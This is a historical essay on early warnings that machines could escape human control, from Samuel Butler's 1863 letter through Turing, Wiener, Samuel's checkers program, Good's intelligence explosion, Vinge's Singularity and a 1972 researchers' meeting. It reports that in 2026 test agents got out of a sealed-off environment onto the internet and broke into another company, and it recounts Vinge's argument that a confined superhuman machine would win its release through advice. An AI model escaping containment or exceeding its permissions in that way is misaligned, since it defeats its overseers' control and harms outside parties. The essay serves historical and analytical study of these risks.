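# Early warnings about machine intelligence, the case of Ted Kaczynski, and why the warnings changed little

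## What the early warnings were about

Warnings that machines might outgrow human control go back at least to 13 June 1863, when *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler wrote it under the name Cellarius. He was a young Cambridge graduate who had come to New Zealand to farm sheep, and he later became known as a satirist. Over the next century and a half, mathematicians and computer scientists took up the subject in earnest, calling it machine intelligence or artificial intelligence (AI). In the 1990s the terrorist Ted Kaczynski made it part of his case for destroying industrial society. Butler's letter already contains most of the later positions, including the demand to destroy every machine, though scholars still disagree about how seriously he meant it.

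### Butler's argument

Butler had read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he reached New Zealand. Darwin explained species by natural selection: living things vary, the better-fitted leave more offspring, and small differences add up over generations. Butler applied the same idea to machines. He thought they had developed from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, far faster than anything in the animal or vegetable kingdom. He saw the watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century that might one day drive them extinct, and he noticed that some machines carry useless parts, much as animals carry rudimentary organs. People select machines by keeping and improving the ones that serve them, and the rest die out.

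This process requires only that each owner prefer the better engine, not that machines want anything. But people were also giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power" every day. Butler expected this power to become for machines what intellect is for humans, which meant that people were building their own successors. For a long time, people and machines would depend on each other. Machines would need people to fuel them, mend them and make new ones, so Butler thought they would treat people kindly, as a farmer treats his horses and dogs. He thought people might even be better off tame than wild. Meanwhile, more and more people were spending their working lives tending machinery, and Butler thought it was only a matter of time before machines succeeded humans.

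Butler called for "war to the death" against every machine, with no exceptions. He anticipated the objection that this was impossible, and argued that if people could no longer give up their machines, their servitude had already begun.

The trap is weaker than it looks, because Butler treats being unable to do without a thing as the same as being unable to correct it when it goes wrong. Only the second deserves to be called a loss of control. People could not give up farming either, but it would be odd to conclude that farming controls them. Butler's argument does support a more modest and still good point, that dependence can close off choices a little at a time without anyone choosing that result.

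Butler developed the idea most fully in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a traveller in a country whose people destroyed most of their machines long ago. Three chapters, titled "The Book of the Machines", present the traveller's translation of the treatise that persuaded them. The treatise answers the objection that machines cannot breed by arguing that other machines make nearly all machines, that plants also rely on bees to reproduce, and that a complicated machine is more like a city than a single animal. The tone is darker than in 1863. The treatise describes machines as parasites living on the human taste for material comfort, and warns that human bodies may waste away as strength stops mattering.

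The history *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes others who had similar thoughts at about the same time. Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, wrote in 1844 about the awe of watching machines make machines. In 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray explained natural selection by asking readers to imagine boats that could have offspring. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described to a Cambridge discussion club a machine made of wheels and bands that would learn by association, build copies of itself and so evolve. His paper was not published until 1994.

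### Whether he was joking

Some reviewers read the machine chapters of *Erewhon* as a satire on Darwin, which dismayed Butler. In the *Preface to Second Edition* he denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and hinted that his target was a different book, one guilty of "the specious misuse of analogy". He meant Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which defends Christianity by comparing religion with nature. He had not named it partly because *Erewhon* already contained as much heresy as it could bear, and partly because an explanation would have spoiled the fun. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872 he had already called the machine theory "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it "for mere fun", to show that a little ingenuity can make nonsense look plausible. He later wrote to Darwin that the new edition cleared up the matter of his "having intended no villainy by the machines".

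Butler's apology does not settle the matter, because he was apologising to a man he admired and feared he had offended, and he kept returning to the joke. He enlarged the letter for a London journal in 1865. The same year he reversed the idea in another piece for *The Press*, describing machines as extra limbs that people have added to themselves, and the novel came later. In 1880 he said he had believed more in machines as limbs than as a rival species, but had found the rival species more amusing. He also explained how he had arrived at the rival species, and his inference was not absurd. He had started by supposing that living things are only very complicated machines, and if that is so, he saw no reason why machines should not one day become complicated enough to count as living.

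Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, calls Butler "a satirist captured by a serious thought". Allen is referring to Butler's later books on evolution, but the description also suits the machine chapters. The novelist E. M. Forster, who learned from Butler, admired how he mixed the actual with the impossible until readers could no longer tell them apart.

On this evidence, Butler probably did not expect machines to take over, so he is a poor choice as the earliest source for the view that they will. People still quote him as one. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems, quotes his line about the machines' coming "real supremacy" alongside warnings from eminent computer scientists, without indicating that the line is satirical. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, is more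 careful and lists him among fiction writers who saw the danger before scientists did. In 1935 *The Press* reprinted the letter as the most notable thing he had written for it, in a version that lacks the passage about successors.

### Four fears that people run together

Butler left several worries in a tangle. Later writers separated them, though their critics (and some of their admirers) often tie them up again.

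One warning was that machines would act in ways that people did not want and could no longer stop. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, gave this warning in 1951, citing *Erewhon*. The statistician I. J. Good gave the same warning in 1965, and the American computer scientist Bill Joy did so in 2000. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that this could happen without a machine rebelling. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes machines that learn, and so arrive at strategies their programmers did not foresee, faster than the programmers can follow. If an army trains such a machine on a war game whose scoring rules do not quite match what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of everything the country cares about, including its survival.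 Wiener compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns before his master comes home.

A different worry is that people will hand over their decisions to machines until they cannot take them back, even if every machine does exactly what its owner asks. Wiener had this worry too. The Marginalian (2019) quotes his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), on what happens when people leave a decision to "an inexorable machine". The clearest later example is the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued in the 1970s that there are decisions no computer should make.

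Critch and Russell tell a modern version as a story. Companies adopt software that does a manager's job because it is profitable. Firms that keep humans in charge fall behind on price, and the automated firms come to trade mostly with each other. People cannot agree on when to slow down, and by the time the harm is plain, the firms' facilities are so widespread, secure and necessary for basic needs that people cannot stop them. Critch and Russell compare this to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the tree. The story is very close to Butler's domestication, with selection now driven by competition between firms. It does end in a loss of control, but people hand control over gradually, under pressure from competitors. At best they manage a shutdown and face decades of hardship, and at worst they fight the automated firms or die out.

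The fear that machines would take people's jobs is almost absent from Butler's 1863 letter. He expected machines to make more work for people, as stokers and attendants. George Eliot raised the fear in 1879, in the last book she published. Its narrator imagines self-repairing, self-reproducing machines that put the less skilled out of work, then the most gifted, and finally leave the planet to beings with no consciousness. Among the later figures, Wiener expressed this fear most strongly. On 13 August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the American car workers' union, to warn him about automatic machinery. In *Were the Luddites right?*, the journalist Ronald Bailey quotes Wiener's main warning that computers joined to production machinery would lead to "the factory without employees", and that under existing industrial arrangements the unemployment could "only be disastrous".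 Bailey adds that the mass unemployment did not occur.

The last warning is that technology may erode freedom and dignity even while it works well and keeps everyone fed. This is a separate concern because people might not complain about the loss, like Butler's contented human pet. The American historian Lewis Mumford made this argument in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970). According to an essay also titled *darwin among the machines*, he took Butler's letter seriously and set aside only its call to destroy every machine. Kaczynski mainly made this argument too, although he also used the one about handing over decisions.

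Any one of these fears could be right even if the others were wrong. Perfectly obedient robots could ruin a factory town by eliminating jobs, and a machine could escape control in a country with full employment. Bailey's point about jobs is therefore a fair objection to Wiener's letter to Reuther but has almost no bearing on Wiener's war game. The remedies also differ. Retraining helps a displaced clerk but does nothing about a badly specified goal, and a machine that follows instructions flawlessly would be little comfort to someone who thinks technology itself degrades people.

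### The word "alarmism"

Around 1950, Time's *Come the Revolution* reported that people had "pooh-poohed" Wiener "as an alarmist" for his warnings about jobs. By then they had stopped dismissing him. At a dinner for managers in Manhattan, Wiener repeated his standard speech, and Luther Gulick, the president of the Institute of Public Administration, went further. He estimated that intelligent machines would replace some 7.5 million American workers within ten years, and that they could do the work of 78.4% of the men in factories with more than 100 employees. A vice-president of Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer, was calmer and said that new tools always win acceptance gradually.

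The vice-president seems to have been closer to right. The magazine called Wiener an alarmist, although it was Gulick who had given a number and a date. Wiener had described what *may* happen if automation came too fast. He thought it very likely in one case, a third world war in which the armed forces took the men and machines permanently filled their jobs. No such war happened.

Calling a warning alarmist means claiming that the speaker overstated a danger. Checking that claim requires some idea of how likely the speaker thought the harm was, by when, and under what conditions. Turing thought machines that could take control were a "remote" prospect but "not astronomically remote", and expected them, if they came at all, within the next thousand years. That hardly sounds alarmed, though the article that quotes him is titled *Mocking AI Panic*. A harm that hasn't happened may also still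 come, or people may have prevented it because someone warned them. Critics can fairly object that a warning with no date or probability can never be proved wrong, and the public has some right to discount it. The label fits best when someone made a definite prediction and the date has passed, but few of the early warnings about control were of that kind.

### What machines could do at the time

The warnings came at very different stages of technology. Butler wrote in the age of steam. When Wiener addressed the managers, UNIVAC could work out the pay of 10,000 employees in 40 minutes, which was impressive but little more than arithmetic. AI got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1956, and the papers by Wiener (1960) and Good (1965) date from the hopeful years that followed, when programs could play a decent game of draughts and prove simple theorems.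 In the 1970s funders in Britain and the United States cut their support, in Britain after a scathing report by the mathematician James Lighthill. Researchers came to call such a period, when funding and interest fall after promises are broken, an AI winter. Another followed the boom of the 1980s, when companies bought "expert systems", programs built from rules supplied by human specialists, and found them brittle and expensive to maintain. Kaczynski's manifesto came out in 1995, before the field had recovered. Joy's essay appeared three years after a chess computer, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world champion. The present boom dates from 2012, when a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and turned the field towards "deep learning". By 2026 developers were building agents,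 AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Between May and July of that year, agents that the American company OpenAI was testing in a sealed-off environment got onto the internet and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI worked out what had happened only afterwards.

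## The warning that thinking machines would escape human control

In two talks in 1951, Alan Turing asked what would happen if intelligent machines were possible. He gave the first, "Can Digital Computers Think?", on BBC radio on 15 May. He went further in "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", which dates from about the same time.

Turing imagined a "child machine" that a teacher would educate, rather than a computer that works through a fixed list of instructions. In a paper of 1950 he compared this education with evolution. Changes to the machine would be the mutations, and the experimenter's judgement would replace natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter can choose intelligently. Such machines would never die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Once the method got going, Turing thought, they would probably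 soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He concluded that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", and referred his audience to Butler's *Erewhon*.

This gives a reason to expect machines to become cleverer than people, but it doesn't follow that they would end up in charge, since the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. In the radio talk, Turing mentioned an obvious way for people to stay in charge, which was to turn off the power at strategic moments. He did not discuss whether it would work, and said only that even if it did, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

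### The irony dispute

Several Turing scholars think he was making fun of the fear. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in *Mocking AI Panic*, calls his response "gentle mockery", though she allows that it had a "serious edge". Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's main papers in 2004, called the vision of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff". *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, makes the case at more length. Turing also teased the optimists, saying that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. He cited a satirical novel, which looks like a signal of irony, and compared the danger from machines with that from the pig and the rat. He also called the prospect "remote". On this view, today's alarmed computer scientists resemble the people Turing was mocking.

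Turing's talks do not support this very well. He mentioned the pig and the rat for contrast. He said that nobody disputes that another species might overtake us, but we have lived with pigs and rats for so long without their getting much cleverer that we have stopped worrying. He went on, "But this new danger is much closer." The quotation in the Oxford University Press post stops before that sentence. The post also treats the mention of *Erewhon* as a hint about how to interpret the pig and the rat, although the two come from different talks. After calling the prospect "remote", Turing added that it was near enough to give people anxiety.

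Most of the jokes in the talks are at the expense of people who deny that machines could think. Turing predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, and reassured them that they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. In a 1948 report he had listed unwillingness to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals as a purely emotional objection to his project. In 1950 he called a similar attitude the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. It would be strange for him to mock people for ignoring a danger he did not believe in. His mother thought *Erewhon* might have set him thinking about how to build an intelligent machine, so he may have taken the book more seriously than Butler did.

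Proudfoot is right about the tone, and right that Turing wasn't frightened. Turing ended the 1950 paper hoping that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. But he could find his own prediction funny and still believe it. A friend from his Cambridge college remembered that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". The 1951 talks are probably best read as a sincere forecast by someone who rather enjoyed the prospect, so Turing is an odd person to cite for a warning.

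### Wiener on purposes

Norbert Wiener was alarmed, and his case did not depend on machines becoming cleverer than people. He made it in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, which *Science* printed in May 1960. He had held the main idea for at least ten years. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology, describes an article he drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949, which the paper never ran. In it he predicted that machines would do what people asked, which might not be what they should have asked for.

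In the lecture, Wiener disputed the common view that people could always step in and change what a machine was doing, which they based on a popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He was willing to grant that people can perhaps eventually understand anything a machine does. But they may need far longer to understand it than the machine needs to do it, and by then it is too late to act. He compared this to a driver who sees the danger and brakes only after the car has hit the wall.

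Learning makes the delay worse. Wiener's example was checkers. A simple program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and an opponent soon discovers its habits. A learning program periodically reviews past games, works out which weights would have correlated best with winning, and then plays with those. Its designer knows how it learns but no longer has a good grasp of how it reaches a decision. Wiener said such machines could clearly beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

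An off switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. Wiener compared an operator without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

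Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better make sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The "if" is important because people who can watch, stop and try again can get by with a badly stated purpose, as programmers do every day. This makes the bottle factory a poor example, since any owner who walks through his warehouse once a month will notice the bottles. His war game was a much better example, because an army would get no second attempt if the scoring rules were wrong. It would have to rely on such games, since fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from them would probably wipe out humanity first.

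Wiener also made a different, weaker argument. He said slave owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters, and that the catastrophe Butler foresaw would come closer as machines improved. But a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener's argument was easy to criticize because he did not explain where a machine would get any.

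### Samuel's refutation and his checkers program

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In an extract on Today in Science History's page *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what someone has put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or at most "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer has specified. In his view, anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion.

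Samuel had described his program in detail the year before, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), so we can check his refutation against that description. The program usually looked at least three moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. Each score was a weighted sum of terms, such as how freely each side could move. The program then worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine, and chose its own best move.

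The program learned by comparing the score it had given a position with the score it reached one turn later, when it could search further ahead. If the later score was higher, the program shifted weight towards the terms that had raised the earlier one. It used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied, and replaced those that proved unimportant. It practised against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed during each game, and when the learning version won, the copy took over its weights. Samuel did not set the weights, or even specify which terms should count in the program's favour and which against. After 8 or 10 hours of play, the program was better at checkers than he was.

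The program supports Samuel's view on the question of will. He separately fixed a rule that it is good to have more pieces than the opponent, and the program could not change that rule. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have had no way to reject the change. It would have played "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose pieces, and practice would only have made it better at that.

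The claim that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is more doubtful. Samuel put in the rules of the game, the list of terms and the method of learning, but nobody put in the weights the program used to beat him. He could not have chosen them himself because he did not play well enough. The weights did follow from what he put in, just as the answer to every sum follows from the rules of arithmetic, but people are still surprised by answers.

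The give-away example also supports Wiener's warning. One wrong sign would have produced a program that got steadily better at the opposite of what its maker wanted. Samuel had met a milder version of this problem in practice. With two kings against one, a player should win, but nearly every move leads to another winning position, so a program that remembered past positions had no basis for preferring the move that finished the game. The program was following Samuel's instructions, but they left out any preference for winning sooner. He had to make distant wins worth slightly less than near ones, and he reported that several early attempts at learning had failed because he had not properly accounted for this.

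*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reports how Samuel answered people who asked how a machine without imagination could beat him. He said that its memory, accuracy and speed let it carry out in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years. This was supposed to show that the computer was not superior to people in general, but Wiener could have used the same answer, because it also means that nobody could check the analysis before the machine moved.

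Wiener exaggerated too when he said that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel could not foresee his program's moves, but he could halt it, return it to an earlier state, or change it whenever the learning went wrong. This was not a worrying loss of control, and a badly played game of checkers does no harm.

Wiener and Samuel agreed about more than their quarrel suggests. In the 1964 interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener about machines that would be smarter than people. He replied that if people let themselves be outdone, the machine would not be assassinating them. "That will be suicide," he said. Machines would not declare war unless people created a set-up in which they would. Samuel never changed his mind about Wiener. Commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) described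 an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called the fears "largely unjustified". Yet he approved of a sentence in that paper that located the danger in machines that embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel had refuted the idea that machines would rebel, but the sentence he approved of is close to Wiener's better argument from 1960, which was about the danger of machines that do what people tell them to do.

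Samuel did admit one apparent exception. According to Burck, he thought a machine as complex as the brain might in theory act independently of people, but that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He argued that people would manage it only as they came to understand thinking better, and that their control would grow with their understanding. In his 1959 paper he had deliberately set aside networks of randomly connected switches that learn from reward and punishment, because a program designed to learn one particular thing was much more efficient. The systems that have led the field since 2012 are closer to those networks. Their developers built them without first understanding thought, which weakens Samuel's reassurance that understanding must come first. His point about will holds up better, because people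 still choose what to train the networks for.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good had been Turing's chief statistician in the wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, where they talked about intelligent machines over games of chess. Like Turing, Good expected machines to overtake people, but he also explained how this could happen. In an IBM report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could set it to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, ending in either a Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

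Three years later, Good (1962) filled in some of the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He suggested that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only the last million were in human form, so most of the work came before the lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more than the lizard, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

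The famous version of this warning, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat complains that people who quote Good's paragraph nearly always leave out the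 proviso.

The argument's first steps are fairly sound. If people can design a machine, and the machine is a much better designer than they are, it can probably improve on their design. One weakness is that Good compared the machine with "any man", although no single person designs a computer. To set off an intelligence explosion, the machine would have to outdo a whole industry, with its laboratories, factories and division of labour. Many copies of the machine might do that, but Good's definition does not guarantee it.

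A bigger gap is that he showed only that each machine could design a better one. He did not show how long each design would take, and the word "explosion" depends on that. Here is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose the first machine takes 2 years to design its successor, and each new machine is 1.5 times as able as the one before and designs proportionately faster. The second design then takes 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 years, the next takes 0.89 years, and so on. However many designs follow, the total never goes above 6 years, because

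2 + 1.33 + 0.89 + 0.59 + … = 2 ÷ (1 − 1/1.5) = 6.

After ten designs, a little less than 6 years from the start, the newest machine is about 58 times as able as the first. But if each design is also 1.5 times harder than the last, because the easy improvements come first, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed. Every design then takes 2 years, and there is no intelligence explosion.

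| How much harder each design is than the last | Years for the first five designs | Total time, however many designs follow |
|---|---|---|
| No harder | 2, 1.33, 0.89, 0.59, 0.40 | Never more than 6 years |
| 1.2 times | 2, 1.60, 1.28, 1.02, 0.82 | Never more than 10 years |
| 1.5 times | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | No limit |
| 2 times | 2, 2.67, 3.56, 4.74, 6.32 | No limit |

An explosion therefore happens only if the machines' ability grows faster than the difficulty of improving them. No definition, including Good's, can settle whether it does. The top row also leaves out manufacturing and testing, which don't speed up just because the designer thinks faster. If every step needed a further six months in a factory, the first ten designs would take nearly 11 years. Still, the third row is not very reassuring, because machines there become about 58 times as able within 20 years. People would have more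 time to notice and respond, but they would still fall behind. In a note to the 1962 chapter, Good explained that by "explosive" he meant only much faster than any science had developed before, and steady growth of that kind might well count.

He knew that the explosion might not happen. In the same chapter he considered a "ceiling" on machine intelligence, which would leave people with machines that were very useful but uninspired. He thought a ceiling was unlikely, but hoped that if there was one, specially bred human geniuses would find a way through it. An editor added a note that some scientific problems might be so hard that even an excellent artificial intelligence would make little progress on them for a very long time. The editor's example, psychical research, was a poor one, but the lower rows of the table illustrate the same point.

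In 1998 Good wrote a short third-person autobiography for an award from a society of computer engineers. Barrat found it among papers that Good's former assistant gave him. Good wrote that his sentence about survival belonged to the Cold War, and that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from stopping a takeover by machines, and he compared people to lemmings. Good's expectations had changed, but he had already written of extermination in 1959, so this was not the late and complete change of heart that Barrat describes.

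### Vinge's runaway

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave Good's idea its best-known later form at a symposium sponsored by NASA in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called the event the Singularity because people's models of the future would stop working at that point. He thought that computers or large networks might "wake up", that people might join themselves so closely to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or that biologists might improve the human brain.

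Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be a tool for people, any more than people are tools for rabbits. He then considered the ways people might hope to control it and rejected them all.

Vinge did not think people could lock the machine up and use only its answers. He asked readers to imagine themselves shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time. Over some years, Vinge argued, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. The escape works only if the masters act on the advice, so the argument does not show that confinement is impossible. But a machine whose advice nobody follows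 is not worth building, and the more people rely on the advice, the less confinement protects them. Vinge also rejected building rules of conduct into the machine, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than a machine without them, and competitors would prefer the more capable one.

Vinge also thought laws would fail because of competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He concluded that if the Singularity can happen, it will. This is a good argument against a ban by one country, but a weaker one against an agreement among all the countries able to build such machines. He did not examine how such an agreement might work or break down.

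Vinge was more cautious about whether the Singularity *can* happen. Some researchers thought a single nerve cell might do far more computing than most people supposed, in which case the computers of 1993 could be ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Hardware might then stop improving before it caught up, because people could not automate the increasingly complicated work of designing it. Machines would be very powerful but there would be no runaway, and Vinge thought people would probably look back on the period as a golden age. This is another case from the lower half of the table, in which chip design becomes too hard.

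### What they asked people to do

The men who thought that people might lose control of the world asked for surprisingly little to be done about it. Turing made no explicit request in his talks, though he implied that people should stop pretending this could not happen.

Wiener asked scientists to imagine as fully as they could where their discoveries might lead, and not to assume that faster progress is always better. In the 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said people were building systems to tell them when to push the nuclear button, when they needed systems to work out what would happen if they did and, above all, to tell them when not to. He thought nobody could undo the knowledge of how to build computers, any more than Adam and Eve could give back the fruit, but that people could still choose when to use it, just as a country that makes a new weapon need not use it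 immediately. The magazine also spoke to Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at Wiener's own institute. Fano compared trying to stop the technology to trying to keep a river from reaching the sea, and recommended dams and waterworks. Fano's view was close to Wiener's. In his last book, in a passage that The Marginalian quotes, Wiener warned readers not to expect a "comfortable hammock" with robot slaves to wait on them.

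Good wanted people to build the machine soon. As precautions, he proposed giving it "the aim of serving human beings", as he put it in 1959, and eventually having only one such machine, under United Nations control. He was half joking about the second idea, suggesting that if America and Russia each built a machine, the two would probably meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. In 1965 he hoped that the machine itself would explain how to control it, but this would help only if it were already obedient enough to answer honestly.

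Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the Singularity, but he thought people could still influence how it began. He advised working on "intelligence amplification", using computers to make people more intelligent, so that superhuman minds would develop from human ones. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and designing programs that take guidance from their users as well as giving them answers. He said he did not want anyone to neglect AI research or cut its funding.

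## The dispute among AI researchers in the 1970s over whether to act

In June 1972 ten men spent five days at Villa Serbelloni, a conference centre on Lake Como in Italy, discussing how machine intelligence might affect society. Most of them were trying to build it. They listed some serious dangers but agreed, in effect, that it was too early to do anything about them. Four years later Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people should keep certain decisions for themselves however able machines become. On that view, there was no reason to wait and see how able they became before acting.

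### Michie's conference

The meeting was almost forgotten in the history of AI until *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructed it from archives in New York and London. Donald Michie organised it. He was a close friend of Good's who had been a wartime codebreaker and then a geneticist before heading a machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh. In April 1971 he told the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the meeting, that he wanted to discuss "some very startling social repercussions", by which he meant unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's pride in their own intellect.

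Michie's title was "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". By the time the group met, it had become "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". This changed the subject from what researchers owed to other people to the consequences of their research, which might be good or bad.

Michie had written little on the subject, so to persuade the foundation he used a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked with him at Edinburgh. Gregory thought that important effects often start where nobody is looking. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the people who lived there fell ill. He also argued that measuring the results could not settle whether to have a machine act as a judge, because the question was a moral one.

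Gregory did not go to Italy, and the group had nobody like him. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", and Cordell Green came from Stanford, Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London, and John Alan Robinson from Syracuse University. Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow worked for Xerox, Peter Will for IBM and Takayasu Ito for Mitsubishi Electric. The only outsider was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife, Jean Hayes Michie, was a psychologist, but the villa's director, William Olson, counted her among the wives. Green left her out of his outline of the discussions. Olson thought the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

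The reading was just as narrow. Michie chose Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, an article by Weizenbaum, and two technical papers that did not mention society. He left out Wiener's 1960 lecture.

### The risks and the remedies

Michie handed out the same questionnaire on the first day and the last. He asked how many years it would take to build machines about as intelligent as an adult, and whether there was a significant risk that they would eventually take over. (He later put the questions to 67 British and American computer scientists and published the results.)

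Green's outline shows that the group took the risks seriously. They thought people might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, and might lose control "through inability to understand complex systems". Wiener had given both warnings, so the group had reached the same conclusions without his lecture. They also worried that automatic systems for running cities would disregard human values, that machine intelligence would provide "aids for political megalomaniacs", and that even democracies might become tyrannical as watching and persuading people got easier. They foresaw "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence" as well.

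This was a good list for 1972, but the remedies were weaker. Against megalomaniacs, the group considered having the state monitor and control access to large databases. That is an odd defence, since megalomaniacs are most dangerous when they run the state. Against loss of control, they proposed research on "program-understanding-programs", which would help people follow what other programs were doing. The idea was sensible, and researchers still pursue it, but it meant responding to the dangers of their research by doing more of it. Powell reports no remedy for competition between countries. The group could not agree whether it would be bad for people to merge with machines into "mixed societies", and Green classed the idea as controversial.

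At the end they all signed a short conclusion for the foundation. They said that computing and automation were already having "increasingly important social consequences", but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop to any significant degree. They did not call for any action or commit themselves to further work on the subject.

### The case for waiting

McCarthy gave the most ambitious reason to wait. In the speech he planned for the villa, he wrote that with AI people would "understand the consequences of alternate policies much better". Any rule made in 1972 would rest on poor guesses about what the machines would do and what people would lose because of the rule. Better machines would improve those guesses, so people could regulate more wisely later without giving up the benefits of AI in the meantime.

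This is a reasonable way to treat many problems. A doctor may put off an operation until a better scanner arrives, provided the illness is slow and someone keeps checking on the patient. But the group did not arrange for anyone to check. As far as Powell's account shows, they set no date to revisit the question and did not name anything a machine might do that would end the wait. Gregory's buses show why checking matters. Nobody could have foreseen the trouble with the drains by thinking hard about buses, but someone watching the valleys might have noticed it early.

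McCarthy's argument is also weakest in the most dangerous case, when people are losing control of machines because they cannot understand them. Advice from those machines will then not be much use, because nobody can tell whether it is sound. Good had relied on a similar hope when he wrote that the ultraintelligent machine might tell people how to control it.

A better argument for waiting is that technical safety rules written in 1972 would have been designed for the wrong kind of machine. Most researchers of the time wrote out rules of reasoning for a computer to follow, but as Powell points out, the field later largely abandoned that approach for neural networks. But this only justifies waiting to make rules about how the machines work. Governments could have limited who may search a large database, or begun talking to one another about competition, without knowing how anyone would program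 the machines of 2020.

### Why the group waited

Powell calls the group's claim that it was too early "disingenuous". She thinks they made it partly because they believed their research would supply its own remedies, and partly because they feared for their funding.

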